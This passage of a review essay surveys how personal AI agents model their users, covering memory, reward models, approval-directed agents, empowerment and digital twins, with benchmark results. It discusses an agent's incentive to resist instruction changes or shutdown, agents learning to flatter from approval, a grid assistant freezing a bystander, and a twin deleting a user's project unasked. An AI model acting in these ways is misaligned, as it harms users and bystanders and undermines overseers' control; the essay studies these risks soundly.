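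Retrieval systems keep far more, often thousands of fragments, and fetch the few that best match the current request. This scales well, but the useful fragment may not resemble the request. A search for "dinner with brother on Friday" is unlikely to find "don't commit me to anything the week before a deadline".

A personalised reward model replaces sentences with numbers. Xu and colleagues describe methods that represent a person by a vector of rewards, or learn from how she judges alternative responses. In a simple version, each option gets a score for several features and the user has a weight for each feature. Suppose she gives time with family a weight of 2 and undisturbed work a weight of 1. Accepting dinner and moving her work might provide one unit of the first and half a unit of the second, which is worth 2.5. Declining provides only the work, worth 1. A standard formula then gives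 the probability that she would prefer to accept:

P(accept over decline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.82

The agent can estimate the weights by choosing those that best explain the preferences the person has already expressed. These weights are easy to compare and optimise, but a quarrel affects the result only if someone has included it as a feature.

Finally, developers can change the language model's weights, or add a small set of extra weights for each user. Training a model to imitate the user is one way of doing this. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, argues that knowledge stored this way feels natural in use but that nobody can inspect it. With separate text entries, the user can correct a mistake at once, and what the system learns about one person can't overwrite what it knows about another. His system, which stores text, worked the user's traits into 75% of its responses, compared with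 45% for a system with no memory of the user. That is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show that storing text works better than changing weights.

### Predicting how an action will affect the user

Most of these models describe what a person is like or what she wants. Ding and colleagues also want a *personal world model*, which predicts what will happen to her if the agent does one thing or another. In simplified form, it estimates

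P(her next state | her current state, the agent's action, her own action, outside events)

Her state includes things like health, mood, workload and relationships. The agent can't observe it directly and has to estimate it from the evidence.

For Friday, the model might predict that if the agent accepts and moves her work, she will probably enjoy the evening but has a one-in-three chance of missing her deadline. It would make similar predictions for declining and for asking her. A separate policy then chooses between these options by comparing the predictions with her goals and ruling out anything she hasn't consented to. It can also choose to do nothing. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) also separates prediction from choice, and recommends that researchers test the predictions separately from the effects of the help. This seems wise, because an agent could predict her reactions very well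 but use the predictions badly. Talebirad and colleagues warn that an agent that treats her predicted behaviour as her goal may reinforce habits she wants to change.

Such a model is hard to learn from one person's life. If she stays at home on Friday, the agent never finds out how dinner would have gone. It mostly knows about dinners she felt like attending, so it will overestimate how good dinners in general are for her. Deliberately varying its advice would help the agent learn, but it would sometimes mean giving her advice it thinks is worse. Ding and colleagues present the personal world model as part of a research programme, and the hardest part of that programme may well be getting enough evidence about any one person.

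### Cooperative observation

Talebirad and colleagues start from the fact that a personal agent can only use what it gets to see. They write this as an inequality,

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where S is the user's state, H is everything the agent has observed along with the sources it had access to, and A is its action. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If the user is equally likely to want to go to dinner or not, there is one bit to learn. If nothing in H bears on the question, the right-hand side is zero, and the agent's reply can't depend on what she wants, however capable its language model is. The inequality sets only an upper limit. An agent may know a great deal about her and still not help.

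The user is the subject of the model, judges the agent's actions, and controls what the agent can observe next. On most online platforms, by contrast, the company decides what counts as success and what happens to the data. A user may connect her calendar if the agent is useful, or disconnect her email if it embarrasses her. Talebirad and colleagues call this feedback loop *cooperative observation*. They count a change in access as cooperative if the user controls it and it leaves her better off on reflection, and as extractive if access or use grows without that benefit.

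The loop is hard to start because the agent needs information to be useful, but the user wants to see that it is useful before she shares any. Her judgement can also mislead the agent. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish her immediate approval, which the agent can see, from her later view of whether an action did her good, which it usually can't see. An agent that learns only from approval may learn to flatter her.

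One author tested a prototype called Organizm from January to June 2026. He wrote daily logs in ordinary files, and the system used them to plan his days and review his weeks. He kept 24 logs in January, 9 in February, 12 in March, 21 in April, 31 in May and 30 in June. During that time he also added his calendar, a register of deadlines and his finances. When he pointed out that the system had omitted a recurring expense from his budget, it corrected the stored figures and its later plans.

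This case illustrates how cooperative observation could work, but it is weak evidence that it does. The only participant helped design the system, there was no comparison, and he and his colleagues examined the records afterwards. They acknowledge that the records can't show what caused the changes. He may have logged more because the plans got better, or because he had to write a paper about the logs. They propose a proper test that would keep the model fixed and vary the personal information it receives: none, a fixed profile, recent logs, calendar and activity data, or all of these together.

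### Accounts that users write and keep

Organizm's files belong to the user, who can read, edit or delete them without asking a company. OpenClaw's files work in much the same way, and Shaikh and colleagues let people edit the claims about them on a "Memory" page. An account she writes herself can include things that traces of her behaviour won't show, such as why she turned down those seven invitations. It also takes effort to keep up, and people easily stop, as February's nine logs show. Keeping one may benefit her even if the agent makes little use of it. Talebirad and colleagues cite an analysis of 138 randomised studies in which encouraging people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals, especially if they recorded or reported it.

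People don't always enjoy reading what a system has concluded about them. One of Gumbo's users found it validating to read that unread messages might be stressing her, but another said he would rather hide claims about his abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. Such discomfort gives people another reason not to check what their agent has recorded about them.

Holding the file doesn't guarantee that she controls the information in it either. If she deletes an email about the quarrel, a summary based on it may survive elsewhere. Talebirad and colleagues want deletions to reach summaries, backups, synchronised copies and any actions the agent has queued. They also note that keeping all her data on her own devices makes those devices a more attractive target for attackers.

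### How well agents infer, remember and use preferences

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test these steps, mostly with simulated users and with language models as judges. Piskala's distinction between storing information, learning from it and applying it is useful because agents can succeed at one and fail at the next.

How well a model picks up a preference depends heavily on how the user reveals it. In *PersonaMem-v2*, versions of GPT-5 scored only 40% to 55% when they had to infer preferences from hints in past conversations. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) embedded 1,000 preferences in simulated chat histories in three ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recall a preference 99% of the time when the user stated it outright, and 80% of the time when she talked around it at length without stating it. Recall fell to 49% when the preference came up in passing, for example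 in an email she wanted polished, which is the case that matters most for an agent that reads someone's email.

Feng and colleagues then checked whether the systems acted on what they could recall. An agent might correctly answer that the user has a peanut allergy and still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they remembered, and all of them did worst on health and therapy. Memory software called Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, raised the rate for the small model GPT-4o-mini from 16% to 55%, so the form of the record matters even when the information is the same.

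In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at how people want an agent to behave, such as when it should ask first and how much it should explain. They based four simulated users on television characters, renamed so that models couldn't recognise them. Over 99 sessions, the users reacted to what the agent did but never stated their preferences as rules. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and some changed during the sessions. The table gives average scores for four language models. The last two columns count only cases where the agent got both halves right.

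| Memory | Correct preference | Correct at work and in private life | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Text file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct preference supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would have scored 45% in the first column. The search-based memories added almost nothing, and in the cases the researchers examined closely, the problem was finding the stored information. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder. Every system had stored the objection, but only the text file gave it to the agent at the next decision. However, the text file also wrongly applied preferences from private life to work and vice versa. An agent with this fault might learn from her colleagues' meeting requests that it can reply without asking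 her, and then reply to her brother without asking.

For the five hardest settings, agents that had been told the user's preference selected it 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed it well. In a typical failure, the agent chose to hide its reasoning and then explained it anyway. A readable user model can be correct and still not reliably guide what the agent does.

An agent also has to know when not to act on a preference. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, reported that no benchmark gave credit for this, and that existing ones always treated stronger adherence to a preference as better. *PersonaMem-v3*, published two months later, tests for it. In one task an interest has expired, and in another the agent has no good reason to contact the user and should stay silent. Scores for staying silent ranged from 43% to 89%. The best overall score was 53.7%, and no system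 scored above 12.5% on warning users about a mistake they were about to make, such as booking a train to the wrong airport.

Changing preferences may be the hardest part of a person to model. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on six months of simulated conversation in which life events changed people's preferences. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, then preferred direct answers but never said so. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8% on five-option questions, and ten models did worse than guessing. The low scores partly reflect the researchers' decision to keep only questions that five models got wrong without the history. But when models were wrong, they picked the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. For two of the newest models, limiting the history to the relevant conversations didn't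 help, but adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

That suggests an agent should ask its user whether her preferences have changed, though not after every new experience. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after new experiences the participants had planned. About 17.5% of these experiences substantially changed several related preferences. An agent that asked after every one would ask nearly six times for each such change it found.

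## The case for acting in line with a person without modelling their goals

An agent that keeps no model of its user's goals can't act on an outdated one, and it has no profile for a phishing email to corrupt. Supporters of this position also think such an agent can be useful by doing what the user asks and checking when it is unsure, by taking the action the user would approve of, or by expanding what users can achieve themselves.

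### Doing what she asked, and checking

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but its proposal also suits a personal agent. The agent aims to do what its user means by her instructions, and to check with her before doing anything consequential. It learns only what she tends to mean by what she says. Herd compares the agent to a good employee. Even if she is sure her boss secretly longs for a holiday, such an employee doesn't arrange a month's cover for him without asking, because he would probably resent having the decision made for him.

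Much of what an instruction means comes from how people talk in general. If the user says "clear my Friday evening", she wants the work moved, and almost nobody would mean "delete the calendar". Rohin Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, suggests that an agent could follow human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values. An agent can infer little about the user's values from seven refused invitations, but it needs no evidence about her to follow the norm that you don't turn down someone's brother without asking her.

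In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) already tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while limiting side effects, so its agents must sometimes guess the user's intent.

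Critics reply that meaning can't be cleanly separated from goals. If a user says "use your judgement about family invitations", the instruction means little apart from what she wants. An agent that always knew exactly what she meant would have to know most of her values, so it would effectively have a model of her. Defenders answer that a real agent can understand her imperfectly and ask about the rest. That works for the bank chatbot that emptied its user's account to pay her rent, because asking "now, or at the end of the month?" would have prevented the damage.

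But asking has limits, even when humans do it. In an experiment in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant to a simulated shopper who had a specific product in mind. They could talk to the shopper for up to 15 turns, though few real users would answer that many questions about something like a travel mug. They then ranked 15 candidate products. Their top choice was right 48% of the time overall and 18% of the time for travel mugs.

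Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) raises a problem with the aim itself. An agent trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Herd suggests ranking openness to the next instruction above the current task. The agent would still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't follow the next instruction once shut down, so he ranks shutting down when told to above both. He admits that the result feels like a clumsy hack. This is probably a remote worry for an agent that sorts email, but it means that "just follow instructions" soon becomes a ranked list of standing rules.

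Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, gives a more general reason to prefer agents of this kind. He thinks the motives that matter most for following instructions safely are about actions, such as refusing to go behind the user's back, and that these tolerate more error than motives about long-term outcomes. An agent that works hard towards a slightly wrong idea of what would be good for the user in ten years may do a great deal of damage, whereas one that is slightly wrong about which actions need her permission will often just ask an unnecessary question. Carlsmith has much more powerful systems in mind, and he concedes that an agent with any long-term aims might still look for the nearest route to them that its scruples don't rule out.

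### Choosing the action she would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed agents that hold no long-term goal on the user's behalf. He calls them *act-based*, because they serve her preferences about what to do next. The best-known kind is the *approval-directed* agent. It estimates how she would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

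chosen action = the a that maximises E[her rating of a | the situation]

An agent that acts in line with a person without modelling her goals replies to her brother in the way she would approve of at the time. It has no plan to bring her family closer together by next summer. If its replies do bring them closer, that is because she approves of replies that have this effect.

The main advantage of this approach is that its mistakes tend to be mild. An agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that the person it acts for would hate to be locked out of her own calendar and wouldn't mind being asked a question. Even if it is quite wrong about her taste in dinners, it will usually get those two right, which leaves her able to correct it. The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as she does. It acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so it would pass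 over an excellent plan if she couldn't see the point of it, and in chess it would play only moves she thinks are good.

Whether the agent is cautious depends largely on how she rates its actions. Suppose she gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, and judges with full knowledge of what she wants. Then either accepting or declining is always best, asking always gets 0, and an agent that is 60% sure she would rather decline will decline. Now suppose she gives the right reply 1, a question 0.7 and the wrong reply 0. Declining has an expected rating of 0.6, accepting 0.4 and asking 0.7, so the agent asks. For the agent to be cautious, her ratings have to reflect what it knew at the time and how bad each mistake would be, and a plain thumbs-up may reflect neither.

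Christiano defines an approval-directed agent by how a person would rate its actions after long thought, but the agent mostly sees quick approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that people gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may push systems towards behaviour that weakens people in the long run. An approval-directed agent trained on thumbs-up data would have the same problem.

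### Is a prediction of approval a user model?

A system that predicts a person's ratings has, in a broad sense, at least an implicit model of her. Defenders of this approach can best reply by accepting the point and explaining that the system models her judgements of actions rather than her goals, and that this changes what the agent does.

Suppose an agent acts for a woman and its goal is to bring her closer to her family. It might work out that her brother would visit more often if he knew how lonely she had been, and tell him. An agent that scores only the outcome would rate this plan highly. An approval-directed agent scores the act of telling him by whether she would approve, and it needs little insight to predict that she would be furious. A richer model of her goals would include her privacy, but only if someone remembered to add it.

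This reply is weaker in unfamiliar situations. When she has never faced a situation before, the agent may have to work out what she is trying to achieve in order to predict her rating, which means modelling her goals after all. Christiano answers that the agent can also choose its reasoning steps by approval, and think about her goals only where she would want it to. It can't choose every step this way, because at some level a program simply runs its next instruction.

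Choosing the reply with the highest predicted rating also tends to select replies that the predictor overrates. This hardly matters when there are three possible replies, but among ten thousand drafts, the top-rated one may well be badly overrated. Restricting the agent to the sort of reply a person might ordinarily send would help, though it would make the agent somewhat less inventive.

Commercial pressure may be harder to deal with. In the discussion of Shah's essay, a commenter argues that agents with goals are efficient by default, and that competition may push the alternatives to imitate them. Shah agrees that this is a significant point, but adds that some chance of causing a catastrophe also makes a system less efficient. Personal agents could face this pressure because customers may prefer an agent that guesses well to one that keeps asking.

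### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much a person's own actions determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and researchers mostly used it to give artificial agents a motive of their own. In symbols, the empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

As before, I is mutual information, now between her action A and the resulting state S′. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about S′ before and after we learn her action. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose between her actions.

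In the example of the brother's invitation, she has dinner with him if she says yes and works if she says no. If both replies are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about her evening, and her reply removes all of it, so her actions carry 1 bit of information. Once the agent has declined for her, she will be working that evening whatever she does, so her actions carry 0 bits. If the agent instead gets her brother to offer Sunday lunch as a third possibility, the figure rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The agent can calculate these figures without any idea of which option she would prefer.

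*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned this measure into a method of assistance. In one experiment, a simulated person was trapped among blocks that only the assistant could move. The paper compared an assistant that used empowerment with one that inferred the person's goal. With the person in the centre of the grid, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded 55% of the time when neither candidate was right, and 50% when every square was a candidate. When it failed, it typically put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant when one of its two candidates was right. A simpler stand-in for empowerment also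 helped real players of a moon-landing game land more often.

Knowing a person's goals is better if the agent's list of those goals is short and correct. A personal agent's list is neither, but the agent can usually ask the person what they want, which the assistant in the grid could not do.

### From the grid to the kitchen

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in larger settings. They replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, and called the result *effective empowerment*:

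E = the average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state at some random later moment, and γ gives later steps less weight. Since the user accepts three invitations in ten, her effective empowerment for a typical invitation is 0.88 bits. If she always accepted her brother's invitations, it would be 0 bits for those, although she would be just as free to refuse them.

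The method has three parts:

1. A neural network learns how likely each future is, given the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant.
2. A second network learns the same thing without seeing the person's action.
3. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and it learns by trial and error to increase this reward.

If only her acceptance can lead to dinner, seeing her accept raises its probability from 0.3 to 1, which gives a reward of about 1.74 bits. Seeing her decline gives 0.51 bits. The average, weighted by how often she does each, is the 0.88 bits above.

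In Du and colleagues' grid, both methods ended up about equally good with two blocks. With more blocks the older method did worse than random moves, while the new one kept working. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated human partner trained to imitate a player. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
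|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowering assistant did best in every kitchen, but against weak competition. The assistant that inferred the person's reward did about as well as random moves in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The table therefore shows that empowerment works better than a failed attempt to learn someone's goals, but not how it compares with a successful one. In one kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It was deferring to its partner, but filling the second pot first might have produced a meal sooner.

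### When goals are not evenly spread

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. Suppose a person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with β measuring how strongly she favours them. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718 and J is the reward she gets, averaged over all the goals she might have. Rearranged, J is at least (e/β)√E, so more empowerment means a higher floor under her average reward. A floor is weaker than it may sound. An assistant could raise it while the reward itself fell, provided the reward stayed above it.

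The proof assumes that some behaviour by the pair can reach every state. This is a mild assumption in a game, but not in life, where people can't take back what they've said. The proof also assumes that her possible goals are evenly spread, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among all the states of the world is equally likely.

Suppose she might want one of four things on Friday: dinner with her brother, work, a film or an early night. If the agent keeps all four open, she gets the one she wants 80% of the time. If it commits her to the dinner, she is certain to get the dinner, whether or not she wants it. When all four wishes are equally likely, she wants the dinner only 25% of the time, so keeping her options open is better. But if her remark about family makes it 90% likely that she wants the dinner, committing her is better.

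An even spread over possible goals is therefore a substantial claim about her, and it becomes false as soon as she says what she wants. Myers and colleagues note that the spread could also describe a population of people with different aims. That reading makes more sense for a machine that opens doors for strangers than for an agent that has worked for one woman for two years. In the method's favour, effective empowerment depends on what she does, so it reflects some of her goals.

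Bits also measure how many different outcomes she can bring about, regardless of their importance. If the agent offers her eight wordings for a refusal and treats each as leading to a different state, her choice among them can carry 3 bits, while her choice of whether to go at all carries 1.

Commitments cause the most trouble for an agent that tries to keep a person's options open. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. People wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Similarly, a promise to her brother is worth something to him because it closes off her other options, but an agent that aimed only to preserve her options would have her leave Friday open for as long as it could. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the usual measure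 takes no account of people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, or how to weigh several people together. Its own alternative relies on a model of human behaviour, even though the approach was meant to avoid modelling people.

### Leaving the decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. When someone writes something predictable, the choice carries little information about what comes next, so an assistant can write it for her without reducing her empowerment much. The training method takes a finished program, picks a random point in it, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text is. It keeps the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest that much and then stop.

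In simulations with a language model as the programmer, one assistant trained this way more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. Eighteen people then compared it with a model without this training that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
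| Preferred for actual use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked an assistant that did less. How much of this was due to empowerment is less clear, since the untrained model made longer and more frequent suggestions, which people may simply have found annoying. The simulations help a little, because they included an untrained model limited to 10 tokens. Its suggestions were accepted about as often as the trained model's in some comparisons, but led to fewer correct programs. All the tasks were competition problems, which come with a stated goal and tests, unlike most of what a personal agent does.

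Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually take an action automatically when the user would predictably have taken it. Whether the agent answered the dinner invitation would then depend on the probability threshold. The simulations used a threshold of about 80%, so the agent would leave the reply to the user, who has a 70% chance of refusing. The user study used a threshold of one in sixteen, so the agent would write the refusal. If she had turned down nine invitations in ten, the agent would write it under either threshold. The method predicts her behaviour instead of modelling her goals, so the agent is more likely to act on a stronger habit, even one she regrets.

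### What happens to the brother

The measures so far count only the user's options, so an agent that uses them treats her brother as part of the environment. Most assistants are also designed around a single user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects other people. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goals, and the assistant learned to help only the user. An assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the run is lower than it would be with an assistant that moves at random. The table gives the share of grids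 where this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues call the second kind "goal inference", but according to their appendix this assistant could observe the user's goal directly, so a wrong guess about the user can't explain the 96%. The assistant froze the bystander whenever he tried to move nearby, and the researchers think it treated his movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that other people move at random, which they think gave the assistant trained on it less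 reason to stop him.

Other harms were more incidental. Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up stopped on the bystander's goal, which happened only with empowerment training. In other grids, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left him there because the user never needed to go that way.

This evidence favours empowerment over serving only a known goal, at least when the agent has a lot of power over other people, but it does not show that empowerment is safe for them. Because any fall counts, however small, an assistant that affected the bystander no differently from random moves might still "disempower" him in around half the grids. By that standard, 96% is alarming, the figures near 50% are inconclusive, and 27% looks fairly good. But the layout matters as well as the objective. In a further 110 grids, where people had to fetch a key before they could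 enter the goal, the empowerment-trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 106.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In those 106 grids, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals significantly less often. For the dinner invitation, a holding reply that promises an answer by Thursday keeps the user's options open but limits her brother's, since he can't give her place to anyone else until then. An agent that took his evening into account would have to decide how much his options count against hers. It would also have to know what else he could do on Friday, which requires some model of him.

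## The case for an agent that reproduces the person it serves

An agent that keeps its user's options open still leaves her to choose among them, whereas a digital twin would choose for her, as she would have chosen. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the fullest case for building one in *Guardian Angels* (2025, last revised June 2026).

Gwern describes phoning his great-aunt to ask to borrow her driveway and always reaching a full voicemail. She no longer trusted herself to spot phone scams, so her daughter screened her calls. Gwern doubts that he will be much better at spotting scams in a few years, when AI systems write them. He wants people to have a *guardian angel*, a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. It would screen that person's messages, do much of their work, supervise other AI agents and bring them only the hard questions. Economists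 speak of a principal-agent problem when an agent's interests differ from those of the person it acts for. Gwern thinks a guardian angel would "weakly" solve this problem by making the agent and the person as nearly identical as possible.

Gwern doesn't think a chatbot with notes about its user can do this job. Companies train chatbots to please people on average, although people's tastes differ widely. A chatbot's weights are also frozen, so an hour spent correcting it is lost unless the user writes the lesson down. He also finds that pasting 100,000 tokens of his own writing into a chatbot doesn't make it write like him.

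### Training a model on one person

The method he proposes has several parts, most of which continue for as long as the twin is in use:

1. Choose a language model that can still write in many different voices. Gwern thinks the training that produces a polite chatbot destroys much of this ability.
2. Continue its training on the user's emails, chats, notes and past sessions.
3. Mix in a little general text, so that the model keeps its other skills.
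4. Have the model paraphrase and annotate the archive. A model that has met a fact in only one form often can't recall it when a question takes another form.
5. Ask the user questions, chosen for how much the answers would reveal.
6. Train the model on her answers and corrections, so that each one has a lasting effect.

Continued training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

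where xₜ is the t-th token of her text. The sum is small if the model gives each token a high probability after reading the ones before it. Every new email can then bring another small adjustment, a technique called *dynamic evaluation*. Like the objective that Wu and colleagues use, this sum measures her predicted choice and not her endorsed goal.

Gwern expects ordinary records to become uninformative quickly, because most days are alike and people seldom write down what they would do in strange situations, so he would have the agent ask the person questions. In a method he already uses for interviews, a language model generates many questions, writes several answers the person might give to each, and then picks the question to ask. If the model assigns 95% probability to one answer to a yes-or-no question, the person's reply will provide 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with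 one bit if both answers are equally likely. The model would therefore skip a question with a predictable answer, such as "do you accept colleagues' invitations on work nights?", and ask a less predictable one, such as "would you go if your brother asked twice?"

He would also train several versions of the twin and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps when the user is simply fickle. If every version gives her a 50% chance of saying yes, they may all model her equally well, and her answer tonight will do little to predict her answer next week.

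Training the model as it works costs at least three times as much as ordinary use, and Gwern advises designers to start by aiming for a system that costs over $1,000 a month. His planned prototype would learn from about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages, but the essay reports no results. Few people have such an archive, so a reply called *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation* suggests recording a person's screen instead. In one simple test, the model would have to pick which of ten posts from her feed she opened. The reply's author had recorded about eight hours so far.

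### What the error bounds promise

Gwern thinks it is much easier to copy one person and check with her often than to solve AI alignment, the general problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and he doesn't claim to have solved that problem. One of his reasons is that there are mathematical limits on a copy's errors in *imitation learning*, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that next-token prediction can count as imitation learning, which connects these results to language models.

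Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why copying from records alone is risky. After one slip, the copy may land in a situation the records don't cover and slip again. If the copy departs from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert encountered, and each of the task's T steps carries a penalty of at most 1, the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25.

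Their method, DAgger, lets the copy act while the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The copy trains on all her answers so far, then acts again. If it errs at rate ε in the situations it creates for itself, the extra cost is at most

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the figures above give 0.5 instead of 25. In a racing game, a program that copied a human's steering kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, because the laps were much alike and didn't teach it how to recover. With DAgger, it never fell off after 15 rounds of training. For a personal agent, the equivalent would be to let the twin draft replies and to tell it what to write next, even in muddles of its own making. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the procedure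 to language-model agents.

These bounds leave out much that a user would care about. They compare the copy with the expert, so a twin that met them perfectly would do only as well as its user, and would turn down seven invitations in ten. They also don't establish how small ε will be. If no setting of the model's weights predicts her well, ε stays high, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the error achievable in the situations the learner visits. An irreparable mistake also makes u large. If one reply offends her brother for good, u could be close to T, which brings the bound back to about 25. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes DAgger as designed for a "clean" expert, whereas people can answer the same question differently on different days.

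*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses another gap. Earlier proofs assumed a world that restarts, as a game does, but nobody can restart a relationship with a client or a brother. The paper's imitator keeps many models of the person, weighted by how well each fits what she has done. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action, and asks her with the remaining probability.

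Suppose one leading model gives the user an 80% chance of accepting her brother's invitation, and another gives her 30%. The imitator accepts with probability 0.3, declines with probability 0.2 and asks her with probability 0.5. As her answers rule out one of the models, it asks less often. Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, where the imitator started with about half a million models of the employee it was copying. On average, it consulted her on 490 of some 12,000 restaurant choices, and no client left.

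Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, apart from a small chance that the imitator drops the true model of the person. This is close to the assurance someone would want before handing over her inbox. However, the guaranteed upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the person. The imitator's models must also include a true model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many contexts. The proof also assumes that other people react the same way whether the person or the imitator acts, but her brother might mind that a program answered him.

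### From a good copy to a trustworthy one

Gwern's argument for trusting a twin has roughly three premises:

- a model trained well enough on one person shares her values;
- an agent that shares her values is her ally;
- an agent with one fixed user is harder to turn against her than one that obeys whoever writes to it.

If all three hold, she can trust the twin as much as she trusts herself.

He supports the claim about shared values with a practical view of personal identity, on which a person's personality, values and preferences make her who she is, not her memories or her body. He also thinks the main differences between people are fairly simple and might take only thousands of bits to describe. Whether models capture these differences has to be measured, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stay close to population averages. A person whose wishes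 conflict also has no single set of values for a model to copy.

Even a correct prediction can lead to the wrong action. In the discussion of *Guardian Angels* on LessWrong, a forum for debating AI and rationality, a commenter who had tried to train language models on his own behaviour imagines an agent that deletes one of his unfinished projects. It predicts, perhaps correctly, that he will never finish the project and will need the storage space. He would still be angry, because he wanted to keep it. Gwern's general answer is that a twin should ask when it is unsure, and learn from the answer. That wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the twin was sure what he would do and treated its prediction as permission to do it now.

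### When a copy wants something for itself

Another LessWrong commenter doubts that sharing a person's values would make an agent her ally. Many of a person's preferences are about herself, and an agent that copies them may end up with preferences about itself instead of her.

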